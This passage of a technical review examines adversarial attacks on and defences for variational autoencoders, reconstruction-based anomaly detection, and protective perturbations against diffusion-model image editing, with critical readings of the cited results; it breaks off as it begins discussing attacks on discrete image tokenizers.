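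The direct evidence for the hypothesis is fairly weak. On 500 attacked MNIST inputs, the correction shifted the codes towards higher scores (p = 0.029). The effect on reconstructions is much clearer. The table uses a limit of 0.1 per pixel, and its accuracy figures are for a linear classifier trained on the codes.

| Dataset | Similarity of reconstructions, VAE → corrected | Accuracy without attack, VAE → corrected | Accuracy under attack, VAE → corrected |
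|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| Colour MNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |

Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the method does not reduce performance on unaltered inputs holds for reconstruction but not for classification. The squared reconstruction error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478, while classification lost between 14 and 58 points. The classifier learned from the encoder's mean codes, but the chain returns random draws from a different distribution, so retraining the classifier on corrected codes might recover some of the loss.

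The correction also improved NVAE's reconstructions on MNIST and CelebA, but it is slow. The small VAE needs 0.0001 seconds per MNIST image without the correction and 0.05 seconds with 500 steps. NVAE needs 0.43 seconds per face without it, 6.5 seconds with 100 steps and 63 seconds with 1,000. In tests on MNIST and Colour MNIST, most of the gain came within the first 100 steps.

### An attacker who knows about the correction

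In the main experiments, the attacker had the encoder but did not account for the correction. Kuzina and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the correction needs the decoder, which an attacker might not have. When the sender and receiver share a published VAE, however, the attacker has the decoder too.

They also tested an informed attacker, who ran the chain inside the search and tried to move the corrected code. The attack failed whatever the limit on the perturbation, and the two reconstructions stayed about as similar as the two inputs. When the limit was very large, the attacker resorted to drawing a different digit, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. A defence that relies on the decoder should have this effect. In the toy example, an informed attacker with a budget of 0.2 could only change x₁, which moves the corrected output by about 0.2 instead of 1.02.

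But the attack may fail partly because its gradients are noisy. The chain follows a different random path at every step of the search, so each gradient points in a slightly different direction, and Kuzina and colleagues give this as one reason the attack is hard. They cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who broke classifier defences with attacks tailored to each one. Athalye and colleagues showed that a defence that only obscures the gradient gives a false sense of security. Kuzina and colleagues left tailored attacks on VAEs to future work.

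Attackers usually get around a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over many runs. With 50 search steps and 100 chains of 500 steps at each search step, running the chains would take about 4 minutes per MNIST image, so this test is easy to run on a small VAE. For NVAE, the chains would take almost two days per face, not counting the gradients.

The results for GRILL, the attack by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, support the same conclusion. GRILL outperformed ordinary attacks by the widest margin on NVAE with a defence that also adjusts the code before decoding. Tests that use only ordinary attacks can therefore make this type of defence look better than it is.

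### Adversarial training for Stable Diffusion's encoder

The defences discussed so far used small images or models that few people deploy. SRL-VAE, the method in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, further trains the encoder of the pretrained VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It keeps the decoder fixed so that existing generators can still use the VAE.

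Training alternates between two tasks. First, a ten-step PGD search changes each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, to make the reconstruction as different as possible from the clean image. The difference combines squared error with LPIPS. Then the encoder learns to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one. An extra term, the originality loss, keeps its codes for clean images close to those of the old encoder:

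$$\lVert \mu - \mu_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \log\sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

The training made one pass through 100,000 images, in 5,000 steps of 20 images each. The SRL-VAE paper describes this as the first adversarial training designed for VAEs, although smooth encoders had already been trained on attacked images five years earlier. SRL-VAE differs from them in comparing images rather than codes and in working on a large existing model.

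Robust training usually makes a model worse on clean inputs, but here most measures improved. An up arrow means that higher is better.

| Dataset | Encoder | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| MS-COCO | SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet | original | 23.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet | SRL-VAE | 24.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 3.09 |

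LPIPS, which is meant to match human perception, became slightly worse. Without the originality loss, PSNR and LPIPS diverged much more. On MS-COCO, PSNR rose further to 26.55, but LPIPS worsened to 0.23 and FID to 15.46. One would expect this combination from blurrier images.

New image generators trained on each encoder for 50,000 steps had similar FIDs, 91.27 for SRL-VAE and 91.54 for the original. An FID above 90 is poor, so fully trained generators might still differ.

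To test robustness, the researchers used perturbations from PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, which alter pictures so that image generators cannot edit or imitate them properly. On pictures altered by PhotoGuard, the PSNR of the reconstructions rose from 19.67 with the original encoder to 27.23 with SRL-VAE, a squared error almost six times smaller. The researchers also edited 100 pictures with and without protection. The FID between the two sets of edits fell from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. Photographers who rely on these tools would regard the same result as a successful attack on their protection.

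SRL-VAE also resisted Nightshade, a method that poisons a generator's training images so that a request for one thing produces another. The defence kept working against perturbations of 15/255 per pixel, nearly twice the limit used in its own training.

These tests don't show how well SRL-VAE would resist an attacker who has its weights. The main experiments reuse perturbation methods designed for existing generators, and the main text describes no attack optimised against the new encoder. The supporting analysis moves images in two random directions and finds that the codes change more smoothly than before. But Kos and colleagues had already found that random noise barely disturbs an undefended VAE, so random directions are a poor test. Training ran a fresh PGD search against the encoder at every step, so some resistance to an informed attacker is plausible. Measuring that resistance would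 require running the same search against the finished encoder, with more steps and several starting points.

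## Does a variational autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly?

Most of the inputs described so far came from an attacker. Autoencoders also often reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well when nobody has altered them, which is a problem for the many systems that need them to reconstruct such inputs badly.

### The assumption behind anomaly detection

An anomaly detector looks for inputs that differ from normal ones, such as a scratched part on a production line or an intrusion in network traffic. Designers often have few examples of anomalies, so they train on normal data alone. Detection by reconstruction then has three steps:

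1. Train an autoencoder on normal inputs only.
2. Reconstruct each new input and measure its reconstruction error.
3. Raise an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold.

The threshold can be set from normal data. If 1% of fresh normal inputs have an error above 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives false alarms on about 1% of normal inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) lists this control over false alarms as one advantage of the method for radar.

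We can't tell from the threshold how many anomalies the detector misses. That depends on the assumption that a model trained on normal data reconstructs anything else badly. The reasoning is that a short code has room only for what varies among normal inputs, so it loses whatever is peculiar to an anomaly. The toy input (2, 3) fits this reasoning, with an error of about 15.3 compared with 0 for the training data.

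Researchers usually test the assumption with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector usually scores the normal input as more anomalous.

### Reconstruction probability

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, replaced the reconstruction error with a score that uses the VAE's distributions. It works as follows:

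1. Encode the input x to get the mean and standard deviation of its posterior.
2. Draw L codes from the posterior.
3. Decode each code into a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel.
4. Compute the probability of x under each of these L distributions and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

As a formula, the score is

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x|z_l), \qquad z_l \sim q(z|x)$$

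The standard deviations reduce the penalty for errors where normal data vary a lot. An error of 0.3 in a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the log probability by 4.5, while the same error in a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it by 0.18.

An and Cho describe the score as an estimate of the ELBO's reconstruction term, but that term averages log probabilities, while the formula above averages the probabilities themselves. The difference can be large. If two draws give log probabilities of −10 and −100, the log of the average probability is about −10.7, while the average log probability is −55. An input that reconstructs well in only some draws can therefore still score well under the formula above.

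They also argue that a threshold on a probability is more objective than one on an error, because 1% means the same thing for any data. This doesn't hold for a Gaussian decoder, which returns a density. Storing the same images with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density by 255 once for each pixel.

The score was tested on MNIST with each digit in turn as the anomaly. The VAE was trained on 80% of the images of the other nine digits, then tested on the remaining 20% and every image of the anomalous digit. The table compares the VAE's AUROC with that of an ordinary autoencoder scored by reconstruction error.

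| Missing digit | VAE, reconstruction probability | Autoencoder, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.874 |
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.825 |
| 7 | 0.596 | 0.508 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.135 |

The VAE did better on nine of the ten digits, but both models failed on 1. A VAE trained without any 1s scored a 1 as more normal than a familiar digit about 86% of the time. An and Cho suggest that the model had learned vertical strokes from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9, and could reconstruct a 1 from them. Detection was also poor for 7 and 9, which are mostly a vertical stroke.

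### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Another possible score is the VAE's likelihood, the probability density that the whole model gives to an input. The ELBO approximates it from below. One would expect a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to give a low likelihood to anything else.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. This happened when they trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on SVHN house numbers, and when they trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested on MNIST digits. The effect appeared in VAEs, in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in Glow, which turns an image into a code by a reversible calculation.

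That study's evidence is narrower for VAEs than for Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues show the distribution of VAE likelihoods for only those two pairs of datasets. They used Glow for the tests with models trained on CelebA and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for the analysis of causes.

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, give averages for all three kinds of model. They use bits per dimension,

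$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = \frac{-\log p(x)}{d \log 2}$$

where d is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Constant images have a single random colour throughout, and in noise images every pixel is random.

| Trained on | Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
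| Fashion-MNIST | constant | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 needs about half a bit less per dimension to encode a house number than a familiar photograph, or about 1,500 bits less over the 3,072 values in an image. It assigns noise a much lower likelihood than anything else, so it can detect some unfamiliar images. The Fashion-MNIST VAE also assigns constant images a lower likelihood than clothes, so simple images do not always get a high likelihood.

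Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to variance. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 all lie close to the most likely value, so their average log density is higher by

$$\frac{1 - 0.5^2}{2} = 0.375$$

and over 3,072 independent values the gap would grow to about 1,150. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but its variance is between 11% and 21% lower in the three colour channels. The derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow. It did predict correctly that moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood. It also fits the lack of symmetry in the results, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not prefer CIFAR-10.

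Likelihood and reconstruction quality are different measures. Glow is reversible, so it reproduces every input exactly, and its reconstruction error can't identify unfamiliar inputs. For a VAE, the reconstruction term equals the ELBO plus the KL term, so an unfamiliar image can have a higher ELBO than a familiar one but a worse reconstruction if its KL term is much smaller. The direct evidence on reconstructions comes from example images. Xiao and colleagues show that a VAE trained on clothes reconstructs handwritten digits surprisingly well, and that one trained on CIFAR-10 does the same with house numbers.

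### Why simple images can reconstruct well

The toy input (100, 0) is the clearest example of an unfamiliar input that reconstructs well. The toy model copies x₁ and returns 0 for x₂, which works equally well at any distance from the training data. An unfamiliar input reconstructs badly only if its x₂ is not 0.

The detector does even worse if the normal points have some scatter in x₂, as ordinary data do. Suppose the standard deviation in x₂ were 0.1 and the encoder ignored x₂. The average error on normal points would be about 0.08, while the error on (100, 0) would still be 0, so the detector would rank (100, 0) as more normal than nearly all of the normal data.

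What a VAE learns about edges, strokes and smooth patches carries over to unfamiliar images. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST and gave both the same images. The responses of the two encoders were closely correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. A VAE trained on clothes has therefore already learned most of what it needs to reconstruct a digit. A digit also has less fine detail than a patterned shirt, so blur adds less to its reconstruction error.

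The KL term would be very large for (100, 0). With a standard Gaussian prior, a code of 100 adds about 100²/2 = 5,000 to it, while a code of 2 adds about 2. Unfamiliar real images are harder to detect this way because their codes need not be extreme. Xiao and colleagues tested a score based on how far a code lies from the training codes, in standard deviations. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 0.279 on SVHN and 0.027 on MNIST, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

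### Anomalies built to reconstruct well

The toy example illustrates Bouman and Heskes's proof for linear autoencoders, which they extend to nonlinear networks. Far enough outside the training data in a given direction, no more ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear autoencoder and can reconstruct points on a line leading away from the data. They found such regions in small networks trained on two-dimensional data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not reconstruct distant points. When the data formed two clusters, though, these networks did reconstruct points on a strip between them.

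The same gap between clusters appeared with images. An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 gave an error of 0.022 to a blend of the two, against 1.61 for the best-reconstructed real digit. (The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but these must be totals, since a mean over pixels between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.) The network compressed each image to two numbers, so it was not simply copying its input, which is a common explanation for anomalies that reconstruct well.

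The comparison with real digits is a little unfair because every real digit contains detail that the code cannot hold, while the blend, which the researchers produced by decoding a code, contains none. But a detector measures only the error. In another region of the same model, the decoded image was just a slanted 1, which a user would want the detector to accept. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next, so the result of a check at the end of training may depend on when training stopped.

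An attacker can exploit this weakness to evade a detector by altering an anomaly until its reconstruction error is low, which is the opposite of the untargeted attack's aim. Bouman and Heskes built images that scored as more normal than every training digit, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged all the normal data. They recommend searching for inputs that fool a trained detector in this way before relying on it. They also doubt that training on altered normal inputs is enough, because the codes of constructed anomalies can lie close to those of normal data.

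### Refitting the encoder to one input

Xiao and colleagues propose a score for VAEs that asks how much better the encoder could have done on this particular input. With the decoder fixed, the likelihood regret is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\mu,\sigma}\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu,\sigma) - \mathrm{ELBO}\big(x;\mu(x),\sigma(x)\big)$$

To compute likelihood regret, one estimates the likelihood of an input x with the trained VAE, takes gradient steps on the encoder to raise the ELBO of x alone, and estimates the likelihood again. The regret is the improvement, which should be small for a familiar input because training has already fitted the encoder to similar ones.

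The toy example shows what affects the score. The table assumes a standard Gaussian prior and a decoder noise level of 0.1. It also assumes a fixed posterior standard deviation, which therefore cancels out.

| Input | Encoder's code | Best code | Reconstruction error | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (2, 0.2) | 3 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 52.5 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 99.0 | 0 | 49.5 |
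| (2, 3) | 17 | 1.98 | 15.3 | about 11,390 |

The regret separates the training point from all the others, including (100, 0), which the reconstruction error misses. But this works only because the toy model's encoder is imperfect. An encoder that returned x₁/1.01 would always give the best code, so the regret would be 0 for every input in the table. Likelihood regret measures the encoder's mistakes, so it detects unfamiliar inputs to the extent that the encoder makes more mistakes on them. A defence that made the encoder accurate on unusual inputs might therefore make the score worse at detecting them.

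It helped a great deal on real VAEs. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing the unfamiliar images from the training dataset's test images. LSUN is a large collection of scene photographs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST | constant | 0.928 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 |
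| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant | 0.258 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 1 | 0.994 |

The score ranks an LSUN scene and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the wrong order about 31% of the time (AUROC 0.691), although Xiao and colleagues report that it has no failure cases. They attribute these errors to the similar textures of the two datasets, and no other method they tried did better on LSUN. Some methods did better on other individual datasets. One that corrects the likelihood by the size of the image's PNG file reached an AUROC of 0.912 on SVHN, but only 0.032 on noise.

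The decoder has to stay fixed during the refit. Adjusting it as well lowered the AUROC to 0.124 on MNIST and 0.195 on SVHN, because a whole network can fit any single image, familiar or not. The weight of the KL term, β, mattered little, and the AUROC on SVHN stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 for β between 0.1 and 10.

The refit takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on their small models. Havtorn and colleagues object that it takes a lot of computation for large hierarchical VAEs, because each input needs its own optimisation.

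### Reconstructing from the higher codes

Havtorn and colleagues propose a score that needs no refitting. It uses a hierarchical VAE, whose highest codes hold broad features such as the type of object. An unfamiliar image reconstructs well because the low codes describe its edges and strokes, so the score leaves those codes out.

They encode the image and keep only the codes above level k. They then draw the k lowest codes from the model's own prediction of what usually goes with the higher ones, and decode the result. In one example, a man's sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more levels came from the prediction. Digits given to a model trained on clothes came back looking more like clothes. The corresponding version of the ELBO is

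$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right], \qquad z_{>k}\sim q(z_{>k}|x),\quad z_{\le k}\sim p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})$$

where z_{>k} stands for the codes above level k and z_{≤k} for the rest. The score is the drop from the ordinary ELBO:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A large drop means the model needed the low codes to describe the image, so the image is probably unfamiliar at the higher levels. The table shows average bits per dimension for a three-level VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST.

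| Test images | All codes from the encoder | Lowest code from the prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |

The model assigns the digits a higher likelihood than the clothes when all codes come from the encoder. Without the encoder's lowest code, the digits' likelihood drops about five times as much as the clothes' and ends up lower.

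The AUROC for detecting the digits was 0.268 with the ordinary ELBO, 0.593 with the modified one for k = 1 and 0.964 with the drop. The drop does better because it cancels the likelihood of the image itself, which favours simple pictures. Averaging over 250 draws raised the drop's AUROC to 0.984. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.811 with a four-level VAE and 0.891 with a stronger ten-level one. Likelihood regret gave similar results, with 0.988 for the digits and 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

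These results are probably a little optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues chose the k that gave the highest AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset, and a detector in real use has no such dataset to choose with. They suggest instead computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score differs markedly from those of normal data, though each additional k adds another chance of a false alarm. They also expect the method to fail when an anomaly differs from normal data only in fine detail. That could be a serious limit in industrial inspection, where a defect may be a hairline scratch on an otherwise normal part.

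Kuzina and colleagues applied the modified ELBO to the faces they had altered to attack NVAE. For every value of k, the altered faces scored as more anomalous than the real originals and targets. A detector might therefore notice an attack that a person would miss. However, they tested only 45 altered images and plotted the scores without reporting a detection rate. They also did not try to keep the scores low, as a real attacker who knew about the detector would.

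### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use reconstruction error, and many describe the same weakness. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that autoencoders tend to reproduce defects accurately and so miss them, and that later methods, which reconstruct a pretrained network's features instead of pixels, have had the same problem. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this problem outlier reconstruction and proposes that the error should rise wherever the training data become rarer, which ordinary training does not require. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) builds on the work of Bouman and Heskes and concludes that researchers still don't understand well enough when these detectors can be trusted.

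Results for time series show that training longer can help or hurt. *GT-PSSM* (2026) describes earlier detectors that got worse as they fitted their training data better, because they learned to copy their input. The researchers checked their own probabilistic model every five passes through the data and found that detection improved along with the fit. This check requires labelled anomalies, so a user without any could not repeat it.

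Reconstruction error has also worked in some cases. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) used ten autoencoders and flagged a star as a possible anomaly if its spectrum had a large error in several of them. Requiring agreement between models reduces the effect of the random seed. This approach suits astronomers who want a short list of strange objects to examine and can tolerate missing some. It is less suited to safety checks, where missing an anomaly is the more serious error, because a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that an input is normal.

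*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes an autoencoder as one of several detectors. The autoencoder scores states and movements by squared reconstruction error, but the paper cautions against reading this error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used part of the OpenOOD benchmark. When an existing VAE-based classifier's confidence in its label was used to detect unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99 with MNIST digits as the familiar data. It was only 0.71 to 0.77 with CIFAR-10 and 0.57 to 0.63 with CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes. The paper combines confidence with reconstruction error because the two fail on different inputs. Reconstruction error helps to catch unfamiliar images whose codes land among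 the familiar ones and get a confident label.

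## Which inputs defeat the large autoencoders inside image generators?

Designers of image generators want an autoencoder that returns any photograph almost unchanged, whereas anomaly detectors need one that reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. Their autoencoders are much larger than the VAEs targeted in the early attacks and reconstruct most pictures well. But some ordinary pictures still lose detail, and a small perturbation can still change the code greatly.

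### Why an image generator contains an autoencoder

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Running every step on the full image's pixels takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, runs the steps on a much smaller code and decodes the result once at the end. *AEROBLADE*, by Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, says that the diffusion model determines the content of the image and the decoder adds the fine detail.

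The code is a grid of cells, each of which mainly describes one 8 × 8 block of pixels. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, each cell holds four numbers, so a 512 × 512 picture becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells, or 16,384 numbers in place of 786,432 pixel values. That is 48 pixel values per number, not far from the 39 in the digit VAE of Tabacof and colleagues. But each cell only has to describe a small area, and small areas of different photographs have similar edges and textures. The autoencoder can therefore reconstruct subjects that its training data did not contain.

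The KL term has almost no weight, about one millionth in Stable Diffusion, so the encoder can use narrow posteriors to keep more detail with negligible penalty. This doesn't harm generation, because new codes come from the diffusion model and not from the prior. It may make the autoencoder less robust, since Willetts and colleagues pointed out that when a VAE's codes have almost no noise, training doesn't push it to decode neighbouring codes to similar images.

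The reconstruction term is different too. In *RoAR-VAE*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the standard objective as a sum of pixel error, a perceptual loss (typically LPIPS), a KL penalty and an adversarial loss. The adversarial loss comes from a second network, as in the VAE-GAN that Kos and colleagues attacked. It penalises blur more heavily than squared error does, so the decoder tends to fill in sharp detail that may not match the original.

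### Small text, faces and fine texture

Invented detail does little harm in grass or gravel, where many textures look equally good, but it ruins small text. A letter 8 pixels high falls into about one latent cell, and in early Stable Diffusion that cell's four numbers have to encode 192 pixel values. The decoder may then draw crisp strokes that form the wrong letter or no letter at all.

The same limit should affect small faces. A face 32 pixels high covers 16 cells, which leaves 64 numbers for the eyes, the mouth and everything else, and people notice mistakes in faces more readily than in foliage. Doubling the picture's width and height before encoding gives each letter or face four times as many cells. Newer autoencoders also store more numbers in each cell, 16 in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

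Yue and colleagues compared eight autoencoders on ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. They then trained the same kind of generator on each autoencoder's codes and scored how well the generated images followed text prompts. The table gives five of the eight.

| Autoencoder | PSNR ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | Score of a generator trained on its codes ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA-VAE | 26.26 | 0.105 | 61.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.58 | 0.069 | 54.6 |
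| FLUX.1 | 31.08 | 0.051 | 52.9 |
| FLUX.2 | 31.52 | 0.040 | 62.7 |
| RoAR-VAE | 32.88 | 0.035 | 63.9 |

A PSNR of 31 means a typical error of about 7 steps on a 255-step scale, which is hard to see. But such averages barely reflect errors in small text, because a word 8 pixels high and 30 wide covers less than 0.4% of a picture of this size, and most photographs contain no small text. On a separate test of small text, RoAR-VAE was 16.93 percentage points more accurate than the FLUX.1 autoencoder, although its PSNR was only 1.8 decibels higher.

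Part of that gain probably comes from RoAR-VAE's larger code, which stores 32 numbers in each cell, twice as many as FLUX.1's. RoAR-VAE was also trained only on ImageNet, which gives it an advantage on test photographs from ImageNet.

The table also shows why designers do not choose an autoencoder on reconstruction quality alone. FLUX.1's autoencoder beats Stable Diffusion 3's on both measures, but the generator trained on its codes scored lowest of all eight. VA-VAE loses far more detail, and its generator scored almost 9 points higher. A code that holds more detail can be harder for a diffusion model to learn, so designers accept some loss of detail to get better generated images.

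RoAR-VAE tries to avoid this trade-off by adding noise to the codes during training, at levels from almost none to almost complete. A second decoder learns to recover the clean image from the noisy code, and another network learns to predict features of the image from the same code. This makes the codes more resistant to random noise, which is a much milder test than a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

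These autoencoders also reconstruct fine texture poorly. Ricker and colleagues cut images into patches of 128 × 128 pixels and measured each patch's complexity by its size as a JPEG file. In real photographs, the reconstruction error rose with complexity, and single-colour areas were reconstructed almost perfectly. The error rose much less in generated images.

### Perturbations that protect a picture

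Image generators can also edit existing pictures. The encoder turns the picture into a code z, and the program mixes in random noise ε:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise while following a text prompt, such as "add some snow". The value of ᾱ sets how much of the picture survives the noise. At ᾱ = 0.5, a code number of 1 contributes 0.71, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If a perturbation had reduced that code number to 0.1, it would contribute only 0.07, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the generator would have little of the picture to work from.

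Photographers and artists can use this to protect their pictures from unwanted editing. One version of PhotoGuard (Salman et al., 2023) attacks only the encoder, using the latent loss from the second section to pull the picture's code towards that of a chosen image, such as a plain grey one.

Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, use no target image. Posterior collapse is the name for the training failure mentioned in the first section, in which the code carries no information. The Posterior Collapse Attack tries to cause it for a single picture, by minimising the KL divergence from the picture's posterior to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v:

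$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad v = 10^{-8}$$

This pushes every mean towards 0 and every standard deviation towards a tiny value. The means matter far more. For a code number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, the mean adds 50 million to the loss and the standard deviation adds 5,000. So in practice the attack is close to PhotoGuard's, with a code of all zeros as the target.

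A second version sets v = 1 and maximises the divergence. Guo and colleagues write that this makes both the means and the variances grow without limit, but the formula supports this only for the means. The standard-deviation term is smallest at σ = 1 and grows in both directions, so an encoder with very narrow posteriors would be pushed to make them narrower still. The means move outside the range that the diffusion model learned from. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model moves such codes back into its usual range, which leaves a watermark-like pattern on a picture that otherwise stays close to the original. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for snow but the output had none.

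They tested the first version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 pixels, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the range from black to white. They edited a protected and an unprotected copy of each photograph with the same prompt and compared the two edits. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher values mean the protection changed the edit more.

| Prompt | LPIPS, PhotoGuard | LPIPS, Posterior Collapse | FID, PhotoGuard | FID, Posterior Collapse |
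|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.563 | 0.617 | 148 | 135 |
| description of the picture | 0.559 | 0.599 | 91 | 69 |
| "add some snow" | 0.573 | 0.620 | 128 | 154 |
| "apply sunset lighting" | 0.582 | 0.639 | 152 | 115 |
| "make it like a watercolor painting" | 0.552 | 0.605 | 112 | 130 |

For every prompt, the Posterior Collapse Attack had the highest LPIPS of the five protections tested. By FID, it came first only for the snow prompt and last for three of the others, which weakens Guo and colleagues' claim that it outperforms existing methods. The two measures may disagree because FID doesn't compare each pair of edits, so it can miss edits that turned into unrelated but fairly natural pictures. In one example that fits this explanation, a pineapple photograph protected by the attack became rubble, meaningless patterns and trees, while the other protections left a recognisable pineapple.

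The attack needs only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the generator's parameters, so it runs faster and uses less memory than attacks on the whole generator. Guo and colleagues also made perturbations with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and tested 100 of them on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion XL. Their method came first on all five measures, but they rescaled the scores so that the best method always gets 1, which hides the size of its lead. Success on Stable Diffusion 2.0 is also weak evidence of transfer, because its autoencoder is a fine-tuned copy of version 1.5's.

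### Can an editor remove the protection?

A photographer has to choose the perturbation before publishing the picture and can't update copies that others have saved. Someone who wants to edit a saved copy can then try a filter, a newer generator or a retrained encoder. SRL-VAE, from the section on defences, showed that a retrained encoder can undo most of the effect of PhotoGuard and Mist.

Guo and colleagues tested their own protection, the Posterior Collapse Attack, against two filters. The first, Adv-Clean, is designed to remove adversarial perturbations and needs no training. The second was a slight Gaussian blur, although the caption of the results names JPEG compression. After Adv-Clean, the Posterior Collapse Attack still ranked first among the five protections on every measure. After the blur, it was only comparable with the others, but it led again when the researchers adapted the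 perturbation to the filter.

These results use the same rescaled scores, so they rank the protections but don't show how much protection remained, and even the top-ranked method may still have failed to stop the edit. Adapting to a filter also assumes that the photographer knows which filter the editor will use. The protection is therefore useful against someone who edits the picture with an ordinary copy of the generator, but much less reliable against someone who tries to bypass it.

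### Attacks on discrete tokenizers

Some generators build an image one token at a time, as language models do with text. Their autoencoder is a discrete tokenizer, which, like a VQ-VAE, replaces each encoder vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. Language models that accept images can use the same tokens as input, so an attack on the tokenizer can affect other tasks besides reconstruction.

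Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok by searching for the perturbation that moves the encoder's vectors furthest:

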